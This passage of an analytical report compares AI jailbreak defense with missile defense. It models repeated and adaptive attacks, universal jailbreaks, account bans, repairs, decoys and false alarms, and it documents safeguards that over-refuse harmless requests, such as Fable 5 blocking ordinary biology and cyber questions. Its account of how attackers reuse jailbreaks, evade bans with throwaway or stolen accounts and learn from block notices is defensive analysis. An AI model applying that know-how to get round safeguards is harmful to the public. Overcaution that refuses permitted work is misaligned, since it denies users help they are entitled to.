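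Biroli thinks the exponential decline may come from testing too few requests. Once attackers have obtained answers to all but the hardest request on a list, the curve describes that request alone, and a single request's chance of remaining unanswered always declines exponentially. When Biroli analyzed random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential decline began later in the larger subsets, as it should if this explanation is right.

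That is good evidence about Biroli's data, but he used random disturbances of the prompt rather than the stronger attacks that Halder and colleagues studied. Repeating those stronger attacks on much longer lists of requests could settle the matter. If the exponential decline starts later as the list grows, Biroli is probably right. If it starts after about the same number of attempts regardless of the list's length, the minimum chance of failure is probably real.

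For a developer, the dispute is mostly about the few requests that remain unanswered after many attempts. On the smaller of Biroli's two main models, his forecasts and the Beta forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and their accuracy differed only when fewer than one request in 1,000 remained unanswered. A stack that leaks much less would reach that stage later, if at all. None of these studies tested repeated attacks on a current frontier model with all its layers running, so the right curve for such a system is unknown.

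### Attackers who learn from failure

Everything so far assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. In the Beta example, each failure lowers the chance of success on the next attempt because it suggests that the request is hard, but that chance can rise if the attacker learns from failures.

Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to make the next attempt 1.05 times as likely to succeed. The hundredth attempt then has about a 13% chance, and the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 93%, compared with 9.5% for an attacker who doesn't learn. The rate of learning is invented, and no attacker could keep improving at that pace forever. A test that measured only the first attempt would record a leak rate of 0.1% for both attackers.

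*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) relates the speed of such an attack to the information in each response. In experiments on seven language models, adaptive attackers needed far fewer queries than attackers who ignored the responses. The number they needed was roughly inversely proportional to the information each response gave them about how to succeed, so halving that information would mean about twice as many queries. Revealing a model's reasoning, or the probabilities behind its choice of words, therefore helps attackers as well as honest users who want to understand an answer. Hiding this information does not stop attackers who are only guessing.

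An attacker can also start with knowledge gained elsewhere. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by FAR.AI, compared random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with combinations chosen by experts. It counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

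| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert tries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Combinations chosen by experts were about 12 times as likely as random ones to succeed on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. The experts were mostly better at exploiting weaknesses that random search had also found, since the two methods succeeded in largely the same domains. The experts did not adjust their combinations to each model, and the test excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so an attacker who adapts might do even better.

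The zeros are good results, but they don't prove that no jailbreaks exist. If 0.3% of random combinations worked against a model, 1,000 random tries would miss them all about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at more than 100 million, so even with a success rate of one in a million, about 100 would work.

### Finding a jailbreak once and using it many times

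Unlike a warhead, a universal jailbreak can be reused, so we need to measure separately how long an attacker takes to find it and how much they can do with it before the developer fixes the weakness.

Suppose that a weapons project needs 50 answers and each ordinary attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time. The attacker needs 50,000 attempts on average. Now suppose that the attacker can find a universal jailbreak in 5,000 attempts, and that it then works 80% of the time. The 50 answers take only about 63 more attempts, for a total of roughly 5,060. A project ten times as large would need 500,000 ordinary attempts, but only about 5,600 with the jailbreak. (All these figures are illustrative.)

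The average leakage in the smaller project is about 1%, but almost nothing gets through during the search and almost everything gets through afterward. The independent-attempts formula may still help estimate how long the search takes, if each try is independent of the others. It doesn't apply to the number of answers that follow, because they all depend on the same discovery.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a measurement that captures both stages. Hired attackers each work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent getting around the safeguards. The plot would climb fairly steadily for an attacker who has to defeat the safeguards separately for each request, but for one who finds a universal jailbreak, it would stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply. If the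 developer stopped the test during the flat stretch, it would greatly overestimate the strength of the safeguards.

The discovery's usefulness depends on how reliably it works. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak very strictly, as a simple procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as if it had no safeguards. A jailbreak that only just met Timm and colleagues' standard would fail on almost a quarter of requests. If those failures were random, asking a second time would raise the success rate from 75% to about 94%. If the jailbreak always failed on the same requests, asking again would not help, and the attacker would have to do without those answers or find another way to get them.

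A prompt that succeeds once may not work again. Monteuuis and colleagues point out that a standard test scores a prompt that works once in ten attempts the same as one that works every time. The less reliable prompt would still be useful to a patient attacker, since ten attempts per answer is far fewer than 1,000. But each answer would come with about nine failed attempts that the developer's monitors might notice.

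Attackers can also share jailbreaks, so a prompt that took one person weeks to find may take another only a few minutes. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a public jailbreak-sharing site to track the popularity of different prompts through 2023. Some went viral and came to dominate the study's daily samples. The study simulated those samples from the votes, assuming that novices chose jailbreaks that were already popular and experienced users chose those rising fastest, so the samples are only indirect evidence of what people used.

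A popular jailbreak is also easier for developers to discover. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the public techniques in their test instead of copying them, because providers patch exact attacks that circulate widely. Such a patch stops people who can only copy a prompt, but someone who understands why the prompt worked may be able to write a new version, usually in much less time than the original search took.

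## How far do detection, bans and repairs limit repeated attempts?

The formula for repeated attempts applies to a defender who does nothing between attempts. A real provider sees many of the failed attempts and can ban the account or fix the weakness before the attacker tries again. Missile defense has a comparable method, called shoot-look-shoot, in which the defender checks the result of one shot before taking another.

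### Shoot-look-shoot

A defense that fires four interceptors at once at each of 10 warheads uses 40, and wastes most of them on warheads that one interceptor would have destroyed. In shoot-look-shoot, the defense fires one interceptor at each warhead, checks which warheads survived, and fires the rest only at those. With a single-shot kill probability of 0.8, about two of the 10 warheads survive the first round. Firing three more interceptors at each survivor brings the total to about 16, for the same protection. Wilkening calculates that a defense with interceptors this good should start with a single shot at each warhead unless it plans to allow seven or more per warhead.

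The method depends on correctly identifying which warheads survived. If the defense mistakes an illustrative 5% of surviving warheads for destroyed ones and stops shooting at them, leakage rises from 0.16% to about 1.2%, even if tracking never fails.

Looking also takes time, so the second interceptor starts later and can't fly as far. Each site therefore protects a smaller area, and Wilkening estimates that the continental United States would need four to nine sites. Each site needs its own full supply because an attacker could aim everything at one of them, so even four sites with 16 interceptors each would need 64. He concluded that shoot-look-shoot was probably not worth the cost for a thin national defense. The saving shrinks further if the attack includes decoys that interceptors tend to miss, because the defense keeps shooting at them.

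An AI provider has much more time than a missile crew, but it knows least about the attacks that matter most, which are the ones that succeed. A blocked prompt leaves a record of which classifier blocked it, while a successful jailbreak has got past every layer that works in real time. To find successful jailbreaks, Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline after the conversation.

### The race between a leak and a ban

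Suppose each attempt leaks with probability p, and the provider bans the account with probability d after each failure. An attempt can end the race in two ways: it leaks, with probability p, or it fails and brings a ban, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker is back where they started. The chance that the leak comes first is therefore

p / [p + (1 − p)d] = p / (p + d − pd)

With a ban rate of 5% and the two leak rates from the running example, the results are as follows. (The ban rate is invented, because no provider appears to have published one.)

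| Leakage per attempt | One account | 20 independent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 33% |
| 1.07% | 18% | 98% |

At the lower leak rate, an account lasts about 20 attempts on average, so 20 accounts give the attacker about 390 attempts. Making 390 attempts with no risk of a ban would give the same 33% chance of success. A ban limits how many attempts one account can make but doesn't make any single attempt less likely to work. Its value therefore depends on how easily the attacker can get another account.

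To see how much the price of an account matters, give the attacker $1,000 to spend on accounts and keep the leak rate at 0.1%. (The prices are illustrative too.)

| Price of an account | Accounts bought | Chance of a leak, 5% ban rate | Chance of a leak, 50% ban rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1,000 | over 99.99% | 86% |
| $10 | 100 | 86% | 18% |
| $100 | 10 | 18% | 2% |
| $1,000 | 1 | 2% | 0.2% |

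Making accounts ten times as expensive has almost exactly the same effect as making bans ten times as likely. But the ban rate can't go above 100%, and raising it hurts honest users well before it reaches that limit. If only 5% of flags led to a ban, a programmer whose harmless requests tripped a classifier ten times a year would have a 40% chance of losing the account within the year. Providers can avoid some of these wrongful bans by looking for patterns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that the company's investigators focus on an actor's behavior over time, because many single requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, could be innocent or malicious.

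The 33% and 98% figures also apply only if a ban on one account has no effect on the others. If the provider can link all 20 accounts and close them together after the first ban, an attacker who uses them one after another is back to 2% or 18%. Linking accounts could therefore limit attackers as much as a large increase in the price of an account.

Bans hinder the search for a universal jailbreak much more than its use. In the earlier example, the jailbreak takes 5,000 attempts to find and then works 80% of the time. If 5% of failed attempts lead to a ban, the attacker loses about 250 accounts during the search. Collecting the project's 50 answers afterward loses them less than one more account on average, because only about a dozen of those attempts fail. If offline monitoring also led to a ban after 5% of the successful answers, that loss would rise to about three accounts.

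### What do accounts cost in practice?

Some attackers can evidently get new accounts easily. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Resellers ran the accounts in large networks and replaced each one Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

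Those accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, far more than the 20 in the calculation. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a single distillation prompt can look like ordinary work, while a request for help with a weapon usually doesn't. But the case shows that a determined organization can get 20 or even 20,000 accounts.

At the other extreme, an attacker can abandon each account before the provider can ban it. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes a malware operation that registered accounts with temporary email addresses and used them for one-off sessions. The ban rate hardly matters against such an attacker, and the only remaining obstacle is the price of an account.

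Attackers who steal access don't have to pay for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the credential its software uses to reach Claude, and used it to attack other organizations for about three weeks. Disabling a stolen key stops the attacker but also interrupts service for the company it was stolen from.

Identity checks are the most direct way to raise the price of an account for attackers. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for education, security research and startup accounts, which fraudsters had used most. It has not published how many fake applicants still pass or what a verified account costs on the black market.

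In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Spotting a repeat offender is a different problem, but it also requires a provider to know who is behind an account.

A trusted-access program applies strict checks only to the people who want the riskiest capabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On Fable 5, Anthropic intends to block high-risk work that both defenders and attackers do, such as developing exploits, until it can better restrict access to known good actors only. An attacker who wants to misuse capabilities restricted this way has to pass vetting under false pretenses, recruit an insider or steal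 a partner's credentials. Any of these is probably much harder than opening an email account, though the API key case suggests that theft deserves the most attention.

### Counting bans

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 edition), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition).

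The sixteenfold rise in bans does not show that Anthropic caught sixteen times as much misuse, because the later totals may include more kinds of ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations, opening an account from an unsupported country and breaking the terms of service as reasons for a ban. The 2025 edition mentioned only violations of the usage policy. Serious cases are a tiny part of the total. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, which were only some of the accounts it banned.

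In the first half of 2026, users appealed 398,000 bans and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them, about 11%. The number of mistaken bans could be higher, since some wrongly banned users never appeal.

None of these figures gives d. To estimate it, outsiders would need three numbers that Anthropic's ban totals don't include: how many harmful attempts an account makes before Anthropic bans it, the share of banned attackers who return, and the share of successful jailbreaks that the offline monitors find.

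Case reports confirm that some attackers return. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. One of them, a Russian influence operation called Stop News, lost its accounts in 2024 and came back with new ones. After returning, it generated far fewer images and asked ChatGPT for video scripts, apparently to produce the videos with other companies' models. OpenAI also learned from an Anthropic report that an operation it had disrupted the year before was linked to one that had been using Claude, so attackers banned by one provider may simply move to another.

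### Repairing the weakness

Repairing a weakness affects everyone who would have used it, while a ban removes only one account. *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Peng, Michael and colleagues, tested how much a developer can learn from a single example of an attack. The researchers took one successful jailbreak from each of six families, had a language model generate up to 1,000 imitations of each, and trained an input classifier on the results.

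The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. In one family, it was trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or as character codes and then tested on requests in Morse code. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time after retraining, compared with 1.3% with the full set. The protected models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and the experiment assumed that the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak afterward.

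This kind of repair is the best reply to calculations with a fixed leak rate, including the one for 20 accounts. At 1.07% leakage, almost all the successes in the running example come from one trick. Suppose a repair stops 93.6% of attempts that use it, which is the average reduction that Peng and colleagues found for unseen variants. Leakage per attempt falls to 0.13%. The attacker's overall chance then depends on when the repair arrives. (This combines a measured repair with an invented attack, so the figures are illustrative.)

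| Repair arrives | Chance that 20 accounts produce a leak |
|---|---|
| Before the first account | 41% |
| After 1 account | 50% |
| After 5 accounts | 75% |
| After 10 accounts | 89% |
| Never | 98% |

The fixed-rate formula would give 98% in every row. A quick repair halves the risk, but one that arrives after ten accounts barely reduces it. In this example, every attempt that uses the trick succeeds, so the developer can't discover it from blocked attempts. The developer has to learn about it from someone's successful attempt, possibly the attacker's.

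### Defenses that learn during the attack

*Self-Evolving Defense*, by Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), automates the repair. After each conversation, a judge model reads it in full. If the attack succeeded, the system writes a general rule describing what to look for. In later conversations, it adds the relevant rules to the model's instructions without changing the underlying model.

An adaptive attack succeeded on 50% of harmful requests against an unprotected DeepSeek model. The best non-learning defense reduced this to 35.2%, and the learning defense reduced it to 7.8%. In a run of 100 requests, a different attack succeeded on 98 against the unprotected model, after a median of three tries. It succeeded on 10 against the learning defense, after a median of 11.5 tries. Most of the learning defense's early failures came before it had any rules.

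The advantage was smaller on models that were already harder to attack. With the first attack, the learning defense held the success rate to 8.5% on GLM-5.2, compared with 10.1% for the best alternative, and to 10.5% on Kimi K3, compared with 13.9%. Learning also seems to have diminishing returns. The GLM defense still provided most of the benefit when Le and colleagues stopped it from learning after 100 requests. In that test, 13.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 23.4% with no defense and 9.4% with continued learning.

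They caution that the method may work less well against new kinds of attack. Their experiment also favored the defender, because the judge reviewed every conversation. A provider whose monitors miss some successful attacks would have fewer failures to learn from.

Repairs can also cause more false alarms. *CAITLYN*, a 2026 paper, describes a system of the same name that uses AI agents to write rules against injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that another agent reads. Attackers who knew the rules rewrote 38 blocked attacks so that they got through. One update caught all 38, but false alarms on harmless material rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. The paper describes this increase as slight, but it would mean 16,000 more false alarms per million harmless inputs. The update was based on those same 38 attacks, so the result doesn't show how many new rewrites it would take to get past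 it.

### Who finds the jailbreak first?

Developers use bug bounties, which pay people to report weaknesses, to learn about jailbreaks from researchers rather than from criminals. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that more than 1,000 hours of outside bounty work found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic has since opened a program on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks.

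Suppose honest researchers spend 1,000 hours searching for weaknesses, criminals spend 250 (an invented figure), and both are equally good at it. The researchers would find a given weakness first about 80% of the time. This estimate holds only if the two groups search in similar ways. Peng and colleagues attach the same condition to learning from jailbreaks that well-meaning users find. The groups can also overlap. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a criminal who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies while also breaking into them and extorting them.

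There is little public evidence on how long repairs take, and the best-documented case is unusual. The government's order of June 12, 2026 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 30, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

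Those 18 days are an imprecise measure of repair time. Anthropic has not said when Amazon found the technique or when the new classifier was ready, and the model's return also depended on the government. Fable 5 was switched off for everyone, so attackers could not use the technique in the meantime, whereas a model normally keeps running during a repair. Anthropic also considered the jailbreak minor, because weaker models could produce the same results.

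Attackers and developers sometimes disagree about whether there is anything to repair. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of what he presented as a Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the screenshots did not show one.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it gives no deadline for finishing the repair. It also acknowledges that some jailbreaks will stay open for a long time, since its draft severity scale allows a higher rating for those with no near-term fix. No provider seems to have published the usual time between a jailbreak's first use and its repair.

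### When looking comes too late

Peng and colleagues warn that rapid repair may be inadequate where one harmful answer can cause serious damage. Some attacks also move too fast for a review that takes days to stop them. In one intrusion described in Anthropic's threat report, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. A ban the next morning could protect later victims, but it would be too late to prevent the damage already done.

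Attackers can also check the result of each attempt before making the next. When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a weaker model answers instead. This helps honest programmers understand what happened, but it also lets attackers see which wording failed. Attackers have already automated this kind of learning against antivirus software. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then modify and rebuild the malware until it went undetected.

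The provider learns nothing from attempts it never sees. In the universal jailbreak example, the attacker would lose 250 accounts during the search, but would lose none by searching on a downloaded model instead. The provider would then see only the last 60 or so attempts, most of them successful. Whether this works depends on how well a jailbreak carries over from one system to another. The expert combinations that often beat Grok and Gemini in FAR.AI's test never beat Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer's private classifiers make it harder to search elsewhere, because an attacker can't download them to practice on. Even so, the provider will often see only some of an attacker's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models.

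To detect more attacks, a provider has to keep more data about its users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company requires customer data for the model to be kept for 30 days so that it can study and stop jailbreaks, and admits that this has real drawbacks with customers. Linking accounts takes further information, including payment methods, internet addresses and the timing of requests. Anthropic used records of this kind to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. A provider could use the same kind of records to identify honest users.

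## Can volume, decoys and false alarms overwhelm the safeguards?

Honest users send nearly all the traffic that a safeguard examines, so a provider spends most of its screening effort on them. Missile defenders have the same problem with decoys. A defense can track every object in an attack and still fail because it can't tell which are warheads, or because it runs out of interceptors shooting at decoys.

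### What a decoy costs the defense

Wilkening describes telling warheads from decoys as a measurement with a threshold. Sensors measure some property of each object, such as its infrared signature or how strongly it reflects radar, and the defense shoots at everything above a chosen value. Warheads tend to score higher than decoys, but the two ranges overlap. Let Pww be the chance that the defense classes a warhead as a warhead, and Pdw the chance that it classes a decoy as a warhead. An attack with W warheads and D decoys then contains

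W* = Pww × W + Pdw × D

apparent warheads, and the defense has to fire at all of them. A real warhead can get through because the interceptors miss it, or because the defense takes it for a decoy and never shoots.

Lowering the threshold makes the second failure rarer but increases the number of decoys that draw fire. Suppose an attack has 10 warheads and 40 decoys, and the measurements for each type follow a bell curve, with the two centers two standard deviations apart. (These figures are illustrative.)

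| Threshold | Warheads recognized | Decoys taken for warheads | Apparent warheads | Interceptors, at four each | Chance of recognizing all 10 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 84% | 16% | 15 | 59 | 18% |
| Medium | 97.7% | 50% | 30 | 119 | 79% |
| Low | 99.9% | 84% | 44 | 175 | 99% |

Without decoys, the defense would need 40 interceptors. With decoys, even the medium threshold falls just short of Wilkening's goal of a 0.8 probability that nothing gets through, and any interceptor misses would lower that probability further. A better sensor would help more than a different threshold. If the centers were three standard deviations apart, the defense could recognize the same 97.7% of warheads while mistaking only 16% of the decoys for warheads, and the number of apparent warheads would fall from 30 to 16.

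No threshold helps against perfect decoys. In Wilkening's example, 10 warheads each come with two such decoys. The defense has to shoot at all 30 objects, so only about 33 of its 100 interceptors go to real warheads. With a P(track) of 0.99, his formulas imply that the single-shot kill probability needed to meet the goal rises only from about 0.67, with four shots at each warhead, to about 0.73. But with nine perfect decoys per warhead, the defense has only one shot for each object, and that shot has to work almost 99% of the time.

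An attacker can also try to saturate the defense by sending more objects at once than the battle-space limit allows, but launchers are scarce too. Iraq had about 15 missiles for each mobile launcher before the 1991 war and never fired more than 6% of its arsenal in one day.

### Can the defense tell them apart?

Wilkening thought in 1999 that recognizing decoys was probably the greatest technical challenge in missile defense, and he saw good arguments on both sides of whether a defense could do it. Two prototype American kill vehicles had reportedly picked out warheads among decoys more sophisticated than a new missile power could build, although he found the claim hard to substantiate. Radars at several sites can view an object from different angles, and infrared sensors add a different kind of measurement. Fooling a radar can also be hard. The United States and Britain took years to develop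 countermeasures they believed would work against the fairly unsophisticated radars around Moscow.

The attacker, however, often moves last. A defender learns what an opponent's warheads and decoys look like by watching its missile tests, but new missile powers may test rarely. American intelligence failed to monitor North Korea's August 1998 launch accurately. Wilkening also judged that most countries able to build their own missiles could probably produce simple decoys.

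Later tests have not settled the dispute, because the defense knew in advance how the decoys in its midcourse tests would differ from the warhead. The Pentagon's testing office and the American Physical Society's panel can therefore both be right, the first that the system has some ability against simple countermeasures and the second to doubt that the tests prove much more. The dispute depends on whether a real opponent would use decoys that the defense has never measured.

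An opponent doesn't even have to intend them, as the fragments of Iraq's missiles showed in 1991.

### A billion exchanges

AI safeguards also face unintentional decoys, such as honest research that resembles weapons work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from scientists isolating toxic components of snake venom.

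In cybersecurity, the likeness can be exact. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as building ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or testing a company's defenses by breaking in
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign work, such as debugging

For the high-risk group, the company says that a request is legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing the work and whether they have permission. A hired tester and a criminal could type the same words, so the tester's request is a perfect decoy to a classifier that reads only those words. Telling the two apart requires a different kind of sensor, such as an identity check.

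Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Requests from millions of honest users already act as decoys, so attackers don't need to supply their own.

The number of honest users also determines what a flag means. Suppose a provider handles a billion exchanges a day and one in a million is harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. (The figures are illustrative, although the 0.05% is close to one that Anthropic has published.) Wilkening's formula then gives

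flags = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.0005 × 999,999,000 ≈ 900 + 500,000.

Only about one flag in 560 is real. Catching all 1,000 harmful exchanges would barely change that, because the false flags come from the 999,999,000 harmless ones. For half the flags to be real, the classifier could flag no more than about one harmless exchange in 1.1 million. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, in which even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms because what it looks for is so rare.

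### What runs out

In missile terms, the provider in this example shoots at 500 decoys for every warhead in the attack. No missile defense could survive that, because an interceptor fired at a decoy is gone. A chatbot can, because a classifier that blocks a harmless question is immediately ready for the next one, and the provider can buy more computing power as traffic grows. More traffic therefore means more false alarms, but it does not by itself make the classifier miss a larger share of attacks.

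Human review is much harder to expand. The classifier has already blocked the flagged exchanges, but someone may still need to decide which accounts to ban. If a reviewer takes two minutes per flag, one day's 500,900 flags would take about 16,700 hours, or about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts.

A second automated check can reduce the number of flags that people have to review. If it forwards 90% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones, reviewers receive 810 real flags and about 5,000 false ones. Two dozen people could handle those, and about one flag in seven would be real. But reviewers would never see 90 of the attackers' blocked requests. They also wouldn't see the 100 harmful exchanges that the classifier missed, because those were never flagged.

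An attacker might try to flood the reviewers. To double the smaller pile, they would need about 5,800 extra requests a day that both checks flag. At the invented 5% ban rate from the earlier examples, they would lose about 290 accounts a day. An organization like those that ran 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's answers could sustain that loss, although those organizations were trying to collect answers, not distract anyone.

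The flood would help the attacker less than decoys help a missile force. The classifier would keep blocking at its usual rate, so the flood would only delay bans and the discovery of any jailbreak that worked. Each decoy would also draw attention to the account that sent it, and reviewers could sort the flags by account. If 290 accounts sent 5,800 flagged requests, reviewers would have 290 decisions to make, most of them easy.

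### How a cascade keeps the flags down

Anthropic's cascade limits both computation and refusals by screening everything with a probe and sending only what the probe escalates to a stronger check. Cunningham and colleagues ran the production version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which measures what a system would flag without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges. At these rates, the illustrative day would produce 55 million escalations and 500,000 refusals.

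The second stage combines two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and a classifier's at 45%. Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three earlier ones.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest design | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
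| Production cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's plain-language account reports a larger drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the company's original classifier system, while the 0.073% in the table comes from a later version that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison. Compared with that later version, refusals fell by about a third, but the production system refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. The cost savings are clearer. The original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and the new system adds about 1%.

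Judging by these figures, an attacker would also struggle to exhaust the classifiers. If every exchange looked suspicious enough for the probe to escalate, the second stage would do about 18 times its usual work. That stage accounts for nearly all of the system's cost, so the overhead would rise from about 1% to about 18%, which is still less than the overhead Anthropic used to bear on all of its traffic. The attacker would also have to pay for the suspicious exchanges.

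The 0.05% false-alarm rate is an average over all traffic, and false alarms aren't spread evenly. If 1% of a provider's traffic were about biology and all the false alarms occurred there, 5% of biology questions would be refused and other users would see no false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

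### False alarms add up

Adding layers usually adds false alarms. If layer i refuses a share f_i of harmless requests, and the layers make these mistakes independently, then

share refused = 1 − (1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_m)

Three layers that each refuse 1% of harmless requests together refuse 2.97% if their errors are independent. Adding layers then looks like a good tradeoff, because miss rates multiply while false alarm rates only roughly add. When two layers make the same mistakes, the stack misses more attacks than multiplication predicts, but it also refuses fewer harmless requests. A developer who picks layers for their differences should therefore expect to refuse more harmless requests.

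Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals with their seven safeguards around Vicuna. They used sets of 100 and 400 harmless requests, and counted a request as falsely refused if a filter blocked it or the model declined it.

| What refuses | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model in place | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal prompt in place | 39% | 86% |
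| At least one layer, each tested separately | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if the layers were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven layers together | 83% | 99.5% |

When the layers were tested separately, at least one refused 60% of the requests in the first set. Independent layers would be expected to refuse 81%. The gap suggests that the layers often refuse the same harmless requests, although the 81% is inflated because it counts Vicuna's own refusals seven times. This overlap did not keep refusals down in the assembled stack, which refused 83% of the set. It refused the same 60 requests, plus 23 that no layer had refused alone. On the second set, the stack answered 2 of 400 requests.

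Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between the layers, which tests of one layer at a time can't reveal. The refusal prompt makes the model more cautious, and the scramble-and-vote defense replaces the request with garbled copies. The probes then read the internal activity of a model that is already responding differently.

The extra layers were not worth adding. All seven layers together leaked about as much under the main attack as the guard alone, but they refused 83% of the first set, compared with 26% for the guard alone. Both sets consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the layers would refuse a much smaller share of ordinary traffic. Nobody would sell a product that behaved like this stack, but the interaction between layers is the finding most likely to matter elsewhere, because frontier developers also combine safeguards that change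 the model's behavior with others that monitor it.

The study also found a false-alarm problem that is easy to miss in testing. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle probe's threshold to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but at that threshold it blocked 26% of the harmless benchmark requests. The early probe largely detected topic. In pairwise comparisons, its scores correctly distinguished requests from two harmless collections 87% of the time, but distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones only 64% of the time.

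### Fable 5 and its users

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that worked as a topic detector. It deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

Users soon reported false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though Anthropic fixed this within days. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) lists bug reports from people who could not get help with a laboratory management system or a security architect's résumé. An immunologist complained that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's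 Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post.

Complaints show that false alarms happen, but not how often. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers got much higher figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports several of them, and *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test posted online, reports another.

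| Who measured | Share refused or passed to a weaker model | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 5% | Sessions, all users |
| Artificial Analysis | About 8% | Tasks in a general index of ten tests |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | Long tasks for AI agents |
| Anonymous test | 36% | 120 exam questions, many of them on biology, chemistry or medicine |
| Vals AI | Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions |

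These figures can all be correct because, like interception rates in Ukraine, they depend on what the denominator includes. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so the average can be low even if the model is nearly useless to biologists. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when a weaker Claude model could answer the refused questions, and at 56% when refusals counted as failures.

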